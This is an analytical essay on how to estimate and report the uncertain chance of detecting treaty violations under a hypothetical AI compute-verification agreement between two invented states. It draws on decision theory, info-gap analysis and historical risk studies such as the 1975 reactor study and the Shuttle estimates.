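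After a clean result, the chance that Arden is cheating lies between 0.04 and 18 percent. An analyst who used only midpoints would report 2.7 percent. The upper bound rises to 22 percent when the analyst includes the common cause that gives the regime its adopted range of 0.35 to 0.99.

Neither extreme is far-fetched, because Arden's decision to cheat probably depends on what its private tests have shown about the regime.

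If an ongoing violation had an independent 0.496 chance of detection each year, three clean years would reduce the 18 percent to about 5 percent. But if Arden had a method that always evaded detection, the extra years would add almost nothing, as with repeated rounds of attestation.

An alarm is harder to interpret if false alarms are possible. With a false-alarm probability of 1 percent, the chance that an alarm is genuine lies between 72 and 98 percent across the same ranges. At 10 percent, it lies between 21 and 81 percent. Boral would then need a way to check alarms before punishing anyone.

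### Decision rules

Whether Boral can tolerate a remaining 18 percent chance of cheating may depend on the agreement, so it has to compare its options. Suppose it can sign the full agreement, sign a limited one that restricts only the largest training runs, or sign nothing. The full agreement is worth the most if the regime works, but it leaves Boral far behind if Arden cheats undetected. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units. Regret is how far an option's value falls below that of the best option for the same p.

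| Option | Value to Boral | p = 0.496 | p = 0.868 | p = 0.992 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | −10 + 20p | −0.1 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 4.1 |
| Limited agreement | 2 + 4p | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| No agreement | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The usual rule is to maximize expected value. Under this rule, the full agreement is better than the limited one whenever p is above 0.75, so the point estimate of 0.868 favors the full agreement. However, this choice depends on a point estimate that the evidence does not justify.

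*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules that use the whole range. Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which Troffaes attributes to Gilboa and Schmeidler among others, selects the option with the highest worst-case expected value. It extends a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945 for cases with no probabilities. Boral's worst-case expected values are −0.1, 4.0 and 3.0, so it would sign the limited agreement, whose worst case is 4.0. The optimistic counterpart, Γ-maximax, selects the option with the highest best-case expected value, which is the full agreement.

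Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If Boral signs the full agreement and p turns out to be 0.496, its regret is 4.1, because the limited agreement would have been worth that much more. If it signs the limited agreement and p turns out to be 0.992, its regret is 3.9, because the full agreement would have been worth that much more. The rule therefore narrowly selects the limited agreement, but it would select the full agreement if the lower bound on p rose from 0.496 to 0.51.

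Adding an option can also change which agreement minimax regret selects, even if the rule rejects the new option. Suppose a diplomat proposes a still more ambitious agreement worth −20 + 31p. Its largest regret is 8.6, so the rule rejects it. But at p = 0.992 it would be worth 10.8, which raises the limited agreement's largest regret to 4.8. The full agreement's largest regret remains 4.1, so the rule now selects the full agreement instead of the limited one.

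Other rules eliminate options but don't always leave just one. Under maximality, which Peter Walley favored, Boral rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The limited agreement's expected value is at least 0.98 higher than that of no agreement across the whole range, so Boral can rule out signing nothing. It can't rule out either agreement, because each is better than the other in part of the range.

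E-admissibility, which goes back to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi, keeps an option if it is the best one for at least one probability in the range. Here it gives the same answer as maximality. The full agreement is best when p is above 0.75, the limited one is best when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and signing nothing would be best only if p were under 0.25.

The two rules can disagree when there are more options. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. For every chance of heads in that range, some other bet has a higher expected value, so E-admissibility rejects this one. But no single bet beats it across the whole range, so maximality keeps it, and Γ-maximin selects it. Interval dominance, a weaker rule, rejects an option only if its best expected value is below another option's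 worst. It keeps five of the six bets, while maximality keeps four and E-admissibility keeps three.

Maximality and E-admissibility become more decisive as evidence accumulates, because shrinking the credal set never leaves more options to choose from. Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even when the analyst knows nothing, so its firm recommendation may rest on very little evidence. It can also lead Boral to pay to avoid information, as with the informant's report.

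It is sensible for Boral to start by eliminating the options that maximality rejects. Signing nothing is rejected even if p is as low as 0.25, so this result still holds under unknown dependence, where the lower bound is 0.30. The choice between the two agreements then depends on whether p is above 0.75 and on how much risk the government will accept. Under the adopted range of 0.35 to 0.99, the full agreement's largest regret rises from 4.1 to 6.4 while the limited agreement's stays at 3.9, so both cautious rules clearly favor the limited agreement.

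Requiring a fixed level of assurance can lead to a worse choice than any of these rules. If Boral refused to sign anything unless the regime's lower bound reached 0.8, it would end up with no agreement, even though the limited agreement is better than none at every probability in the range. The 0.8 threshold is based on whether Arden would be deterred from one violation, not on what each agreement would be worth to Boral if deterrence failed.

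All these calculations also assume that Boral's choice does not affect p, an assumption that Troffaes makes explicit. In practice it might, because a full agreement gives Arden more to gain by cheating. Arden might then spend more on concealment, which would lower the detection probability. An analyst who expects this should use a separate range for each agreement.

### Info-gap analysis

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis to measure how wrong a best estimate could be before the result becomes unacceptable. The analyst draws larger and larger sets of possibilities around the estimate and finds the largest set in which every possibility meets the requirement. The size of that set is the decision's robustness.

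Suppose Boral starts with every layer at its midpoint and lets all of them fall the same fraction h of the way toward their lower bounds. If the layers are independent, the detection probability for a hidden data center is

1 − (0.45 + 0.35h)(0.45 + 0.25h)(0.65 + 0.25h).

This equals the earlier 0.87 at h = 0 and falls to 0.50 at h = 1. It reaches 0.8 when h is about 0.26, so the required level is met only if no layer falls more than about 26 percent of the way from its midpoint to its lower bound. The layers on the declared route could fall 48 percent of the way, but the weakest route sets the limit for the whole regime.

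| Required level | Fall toward the lower bounds that the regime can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 42% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.60 | 79% |

If Boral's estimate also includes a 0.15 chance of a common cause that disables every layer, the detection probability starts at 0.74, so the regime misses the required 0.8 before any layer falls.

The same method can compare the two agreements. If Boral needs a value of at least 4, the full agreement tolerates a fall of 56 percent and the limited one 99 percent. If Boral needs 5.4, the full agreement tolerates 36 percent and the limited one only 8 percent. The preference switches from the limited agreement to the full one at a required value of 5. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right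 choice depends on the outcome the decision maker needs.

Info-gap analysis also covers favorable surprises. Ben-Haim calls a decision opportune if a small error in the estimate could produce a much better result than expected. The full agreement would be worth 9 if every layer rose 47 percent of the way to its upper bound, while the limited one could be worth at most 6.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that the standard info-gap model is a special case of Wald's maximin rule. In his proof, the decision maker chooses h along with the decision, and gets a score of h if the requirement holds everywhere in the set of size h, or zero if it fails anywhere. The choice with the best worst-case score is exactly the info-gap answer.

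The more damaging criticism is that the analysis examines only values near the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so a decision that is robust near it may fail at the true values. Sniedovich also proves that extending the range of possibilities beyond the largest acceptable set does not change the answer. In a simple investment problem with two assets, changing the estimated values from 16 and 14 to 20 and 20 changes the recommended share of the first asset from 60 to 50 percent and nearly doubles the measured robustness. The method gives the investor no way to choose the starting estimate. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls the approach utterly unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can assign likelihoods.

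Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. A worst-case analysis finds how bad things could get, which requires knowing where the worst case lies. An info-gap analysis finds how much error a decision can tolerate, which is useful when nobody knows the worst case. The greater the robustness, the wider the region around the estimate in which confidence is justified. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable amount of uncertainty. But a decision maker with a fixed belief about that amount may choose differently under the two methods. *Review 2-2022* (2022) continues the dispute by criticizing a chapter on the method that Ben-Haim published in 2019.

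Both have a point in Boral's case. Detection probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the analysts have defended a lower bound for each layer, so no large range of values is left unexamined. They can report the worst case of 0.50 alongside the 26 percent. But the 26 percent depends on the midpoints. If the best estimate for remote sensing were 0.4 instead of 0.55, the regime could tolerate a fall of only about 10 percent, and if it were 0.7, a fall of 38 percent.

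Attestation is a worse case, because its midpoint of about 0.53 matches neither of the two likely situations. If Arden can forge reports, attestation starts at 0.1, the bottom of its range. The declared route then tolerates a fall of only 19 percent in its other layers, so it replaces the hidden route as the weaker one. Analysts should therefore run an info-gap analysis of this regime twice, once assuming Arden can forge reports and once assuming it can't.

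### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way to choose a plan without a best estimate. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under many possible conditions, look for conditions that the failures share, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

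Lempert and Groves (2010) applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. The plan was likely to become very costly if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan to changing conditions removed 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes, and a revised plan removed more than 80 percent. The revised plan called for expanding groundwater storage and recycling early, monitoring supply and demand, and investing in efficiency and storm-water capture if the agency foresaw a shortage.

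Boral can run a small version. Setting each of the five layers to its lower bound, midpoint or upper bound gives 243 combinations. If the layers are independent, the regime falls below 0.8 in 87 of them. These include all 54 combinations in which remote sensing and chip accounting are both at their midpoints or below, at least one of those two is at its lower bound, and human sources are at their midpoint or below. Most of the other 33 involve poor attestation or poor network taps.

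The analysts chose the 243 combinations to explore the possibilities, and nobody has shown that they are equally likely, so the count of 87 out of 243 does not mean that the regime has a 36 percent chance of failing. The description is the useful part because it shows Boral what to watch for.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, instead start with difficult conditions and look for verification schemes that work in all of them. They assume, for example, that developers can split the training of a large model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. Under these assumptions, they judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

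That is a reason to choose an agreement that can change. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), an article on the same method, recommends policies with built-in ways to adjust, such as a safety valve that keeps cuts in greenhouse gas emissions from becoming too expensive. Boral and Arden could begin with the limited agreement, test the layers together, and move to the full agreement only if the tests show a detection probability above 0.75.

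Suppose the tests would reveal the true value of p and Boral would lose 0.5 units from the delay. The staged plan would be worth 3.5 if p is 0.496 and 9.3 if p is 0.992. Its largest regret is 0.5, far below the limited agreement's 3.9. Γ-maximin would still select the limited agreement, because its worst case is 4.0 and the staged plan's is 3.5. But by choosing the limited agreement, Boral would give up as much as 3.4 units to avoid losing 0.5.

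The staged plan's advantage depends on how realistic the tests are. If Arden's specialists performed better against the real regime than the test team did, Boral could move to the full agreement when p was only 0.496. The staged plan would then be worth −0.6, less than signing the full agreement at the start. Boral could reduce this risk by raising the required test result above 0.75 and keeping the right to return to the limited agreement.

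## When a single figure misleads negotiators, and what to report instead

Boral's analysts can now give their government a range, but the minister who has to sign an agreement will probably ask for one number. The usual answer is an average, which is correct if Arden makes a single attempt and knows no more than Boral about how well the regime works. If Arden knows more, or can try again, the average overstates Boral's assurance.

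### An evader who knows the true rates

Suppose evasion routes A and B each have a detection probability of either 0.55 or 0.95. The two values are equally likely, and each route's value is independent of the other's. Each route averages 0.75, so a negotiator who applies the weakest-route rule to the averages gets 0.75 for the regime.

But Arden may have tested both routes in private. It will then use the weaker one whenever they differ.

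| Route A | Route B | Chance | Detection probability that Arden faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 25% | 0.95 |

The last column averages 0.65. The negotiator averaged first and then picked the weakest route, whereas Arden picks a route after learning the true rates. Averaging first can make a regime look better than it is, but never worse.

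Extra routes widen the gap. An informed Arden faces 0.60 on average with three such routes and 0.55 with ten, although every route still averages 0.75. The gap also depends on how the routes are related. If the two original routes were always either both good or both poor, Arden would have no weaker route to find, and 0.75 would be right. If one were good exactly when the other was poor, Arden would always face 0.55.

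As with attestation, Arden may also choose to cheat only when it knows detection is unlikely, in which case each attempt has a detection probability of 0.55. The same evidence therefore supports a figure of 0.75, 0.65 or 0.55, depending on what Arden knows and how it uses that knowledge. A range of 0.55 to 0.95 covers all three.

### Repeated attempts

Smuggling enough chips for a hidden data center would probably take several shipments. Suppose one layer monitors shipments and detects each illegal one with probability 0.8 if it works as designed, or 0 if Arden has found a way around it. Boral's analysts consider the two cases equally likely, so the average probability of detecting each illegal shipment is 0.4.

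For one shipment, 0.4 is the correct chance of detection. For five, a negotiator might treat 0.4 as a fixed rate and calculate the chance of detecting at least one as 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92. But if Arden has a way around the layer, all five shipments get through. Otherwise, the layer is almost certain to detect at least one. The average chance over both cases is 0.50.

| Shipments | Treating 0.4 as a fixed rate | True average |
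|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The fixed-rate calculation fails because the result of one shipment is evidence about the next. Once one gets through, the chance that Arden has a way around the layer rises from 50 to 83 percent, and the chance of detecting the second shipment falls to 0.13. If the second also gets through, the chance of detecting the third falls to 0.03. Arden becomes more confident with each success, while Boral sees no alarm, just as it would if Arden were honest.

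It is easy to make the same mistake when converting an annual figure into one for the life of an agreement. A 40 percent chance of detection each year amounts to 92 percent over five years if the years are independent, but it could be 50 percent if they are not. Doubts shared across verification layers similarly make the combined chance of detection lower than it would be if the layers were independent.

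### When one figure does no harm

A single figure is harmless if every value in the range leads to the same decision. Boral's analysts could defend at least four single figures for the regime. The table gives the value of each agreement at those figures, in the same invented units as before. Signing nothing is always worth 3.0.

| Single figure | How the analysts got it | Full agreement | Limited agreement |
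|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Midpoints of all the layers, assuming independence | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.74 | The same, with a 0.15 chance of a common cause | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | An average that also allows for shared doubts | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.67 | Midpoint of the adopted range | 3.4 | 4.7 |

If the government only has to choose between the limited agreement and no agreement, it can use any of the four figures, because the limited agreement is better across the whole range.

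The better choice between the two agreements changes at 0.75, which is inside the range. The full agreement is better at 0.87, and the limited one is better at the other three figures. If a minister asked for one number, the analyst's choice of method would therefore determine which agreement to sign.

Before giving a single figure, an analyst should find the value at which the decision would change and check whether that value lies within the estimate's range. The analyst should repeat this check for each new decision, because officials may take a figure that was harmless in one memo and reuse it for a different purpose.

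### The 1975 reactor study

Nuclear regulators once had to disown a figure of this kind. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated the risk of serious accidents at American nuclear power plants. Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past melts. Instead, they traced how an initial failure could lead to an accident and estimated the chance of each step from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

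The Reactor Safety Study (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The operating record alone could not have supported that figure. Given no melts in 200 reactor-years, the imprecise beta model with s = 2 gives a range from 0 to about 1 in 100 per reactor per year.

The study's executive summary compared reactors with more familiar dangers. It put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year, the same as for a meteor strike. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty as factors of 1/5 and 5 on the probabilities. Applying those factors to the core-melt figure would give a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

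After a congressman complained about the study and its summary, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. Some errors made reactors look too safe, while others, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, made them look too dangerous.

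Lewis and colleagues still considered the basic method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. Where data were lacking, they advised analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and, at most, give bounds.

In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement saying that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

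Defenders of the study mostly disputed other points. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400*, published in *Nuclear Technology* in 1981, cites an industry report's milder view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

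The commission's distinction between comparisons and absolute figures is useful for Boral. Many errors affect two versions of a regime equally, so Boral can be more confident that removing a shared supplier would help than in the estimated detection probability of either version.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

NASA managers used a single figure for Shuttle risk that was far from what the engineers believed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Over 100 flights, a risk of 1 in 100 per flight implies a 63 percent chance of losing at least one Shuttle, while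 a risk of 1 in 100,000 implies a 0.1 percent chance.

Estimates for the main engines varied just as much. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Averaging the two estimates would have hidden that some engineers thought the risk was a thousand times higher than their managers did. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, a common choice for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 1 in 3,200.

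The flight record supported the engineers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Boral's negotiators could make the same mistake by treating the required level of 0.8, which is what the government wants from the regime, as an estimate of what the regime will achieve.

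Feynman also described how NASA misread its own warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets by up to a third of their radius. Officials concluded that the seals had a safety factor of three. But the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied.

A verification trial can mislead in the same way. If a layer detects a violation only because the test team made a careless mistake, the trial counts as a success but is also a warning. Analysts should record such cases separately.

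### Manski's argument against unwarranted certainty

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) criticizes researchers who report exact predictions based on assumptions they cannot support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the US federal budget. In 2017, it predicted that a health-care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high estimate, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. He worries that the public will stop trusting the office if someone exposes how fragile its figures are, much as happened to the reactor study.

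Manski also argues that people who act as if one value were true have no reason to learn more. Boral's choice of agreement illustrates this. The staged plan, which tests the layers before moving to the full agreement, loses 0.5 units to delay. At any single detection probability, it is worth 0.5 less than the better of the two agreements. At 0.87, for example, the full agreement is worth 7.4 and the staged plan 6.9. An analyst who worked with one figure would therefore never recommend the staged plan, even though it had by far the smallest regret across the range for independent layers.

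He recommends starting with assumptions weak enough to be credible, reporting what follows from them, and then adding stronger ones. For Boral, the report would start with the range of 0.30 to 1 for unknown dependence, then show how each stronger assumption about the layers narrows it. Experts from Arden and Boral might all accept the first range, and they would then know that they disagreed about whether the layers could fail together.

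Manski considers several defenses of exact figures, including the claim that clients cannot cope with anything else. He quotes the econometrician Jerry Hausman, who told him at a conference in 1988, "The client needs a point." Manski replies that clinical intolerance of uncertainty is rare, citing surveys in which at most about 7 percent of people ever have the broader anxiety disorder that includes it. This is weak evidence about ministers, who may dislike ranges without having a disorder. He argues more convincingly that people vary widely in how they deal with uncertainty.

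Another defense of a single figure is that it helps a group act together. Manski accepts this for accounting rules. The United States needs one population figure for each state to divide the seats in the House of Representatives, even though every census contains errors. An AI agreement likewise needs exact numbers for how many inspections are allowed each year and how large a training run must be before the parties have to declare it. The parties can agree on such rules without claiming that anyone has measured the detection probability exactly.

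### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

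Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by only 0.03. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of an article on unemployment, and a range had no significant effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

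The format also mattered in the third experiment. A range printed next to a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range on its own did. Calling a number "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that the number was uncertain. This is a reason for Boral's analysts to put an average next to their range, with a warning about what the average assumes.

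Other studies have mostly had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, and found that a range might slightly lower trust in a number but did not affect trust in its source. Earlier results were more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants in several studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8 and 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

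These experiments show that a range need not destroy trust. However, none of them involved negotiators, and the participants did not hear a political opponent use the range to attack the number, so the experiments do not show that a treaty's supporters can safely publish one.

Research on forecasting supports using precise probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analyzed 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, to imitate the vague phrases that intelligence agencies use, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. The table gives the average increase in error for all forecasters and for superforecasters, the top 2 percent each year.

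| Categories | Similar to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7 | Terms such as "likely" and "very likely" | 1.9% | 40% |

Vague words can also mislead readers. Friedman and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

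These results favor numbers over words, so they are consistent with reporting a range of 0.35 to 0.99. But Friedman and colleagues also argue that a probability range should be reduced to its midpoint, because the midpoint is the expected value if every probability in the range is equally likely. This reasoning is correct for a single event. Boral's analysts, however, have no basis for assuming that the values are equally likely. Even if they did, the shipment example shows that an average that is right for one attempt can be badly wrong for five.

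The forecasters also had an advantage over Boral because their predictions could be scored. They made them an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and judges then recorded what had happened. Nobody can score Boral's estimate if Arden's violation is never detected.

### When each side quotes its preferred bound

Opponents of the agreement can say the chance of catching Arden may be only 0.35, while supporters can say it may be 0.99. Both statements are accurate, and a public argument over the two figures could be worse than one over a single figure.

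Climate policy has had a similar problem. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. A National Academies report concluded that greenhouse gases endanger the public but did not discuss what cutting emissions would cost. A Department of Energy report by five scientists known for their contrarian views stressed those costs and played down the damage. It also stated that climate models give estimates from 1.8°C to 5.7°C for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The same report said that no emission controls would be worth their cost if long-run warming were below 2°C, but that aggressive controls would become more urgent above 4.5°C, so a person could defend opposite policies by choosing different ends of the range.

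Manski recommends comparing the costs and benefits of each policy across the whole range. He expects this to make discussion more productive but offers no test of whether it does. For Boral, the comparison at least weakens both slogans. At the opponents' own figure of 0.35, the limited agreement is worth 3.4, no agreement is worth 3.0, and the full agreement is worth −3.0. Opponents therefore can't use that figure to justify rejecting both agreements, and supporters can't justify the full agreement by quoting 0.99 alone.

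Opponents can also demand more certainty without proposing a figure. Daley warns that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, and that limiting this exposure leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand further checks. The American and Soviet negotiators of 1963 never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

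In Boral, such demands could go on forever. Until the government deals with common causes, no number of tests on individual layers would satisfy someone who insists on 0.8. Before any tests, the government should therefore announce which results would be enough.

Daley imagines a technical secretariat that both states run jointly. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access to a site if it found evidence of a violation. The states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. A body like this could also publish an official range, with experts from both sides approving the reason for each bound. Neither government could then easily dismiss the range as the other's propaganda. But Arden's experts would have a motive to overstate how well the regime works, so Boral would still need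 a private estimate.

Shih and colleagues want to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that others can check. They describe three complementary ways to do this, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also discuss how the United States and China could conduct research on verification that both trust. Joint tests would give the two sides a common record of detections and misses. But a potential violator would also learn from the tests how the layers work, so Boral might share the results of some tests but not the methods.

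Some officials will reject any range and ask for a yes or a no. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has an answer for those who want to hear only whether something is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that the word "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can answer without qualification once that level is defined. If Boral's government defines "verifiable" as a lower bound of at least 0.8, the answer is "not yet".

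### A model statement

Negotiators need a statement so short that nobody will summarize it further. Each bound should appear next to the reason for it, which makes selective quotation harder. A public version should leave out which layer is weakest and what tests are planned, because Arden will read it too. The confidential version below uses the invented figures for Arden and Boral.

> If Arden attempts an undeclared training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents with the full resources of a state, the proposed regime has a 0.35 to 0.99 chance of detecting it within 12 months. The evidence does not show which values are likelier. A rough average is 0.7, but the true figure is probably lower if Arden has tested the regime in private. The low end assumes that every layer performs as badly as the evidence allows and that there is a 0.3 chance that a single cause, such as an insider, disables them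 all, while the high end assumes the best performance the evidence allows and no such cause. Apart from such a cause, the estimate assumes that the layers fail independently. With no assumption about how they fail together, the range would be 0.30 to 1. The limited agreement is better than none across the whole range, but the full agreement is better than the limited one only above 0.75, so the evidence does not settle that choice. The regime does not yet meet the required level of 0.8. Boral should first remove possible common causes, then test remote sensing, the layer that contributes most to the uncertainty about hidden data centers. If a realistic test team hides 19 buildings and satellites find at least 18, the lower bound for this layer would rise from 0.2 to 0.68. The regime would then reach 0.8 if a separate test raised the lower bound for attestation from 0.1 to 0.56. If remote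 sensing fails its test and chip accounting cannot make up the difference, Boral should not sign the full agreement.
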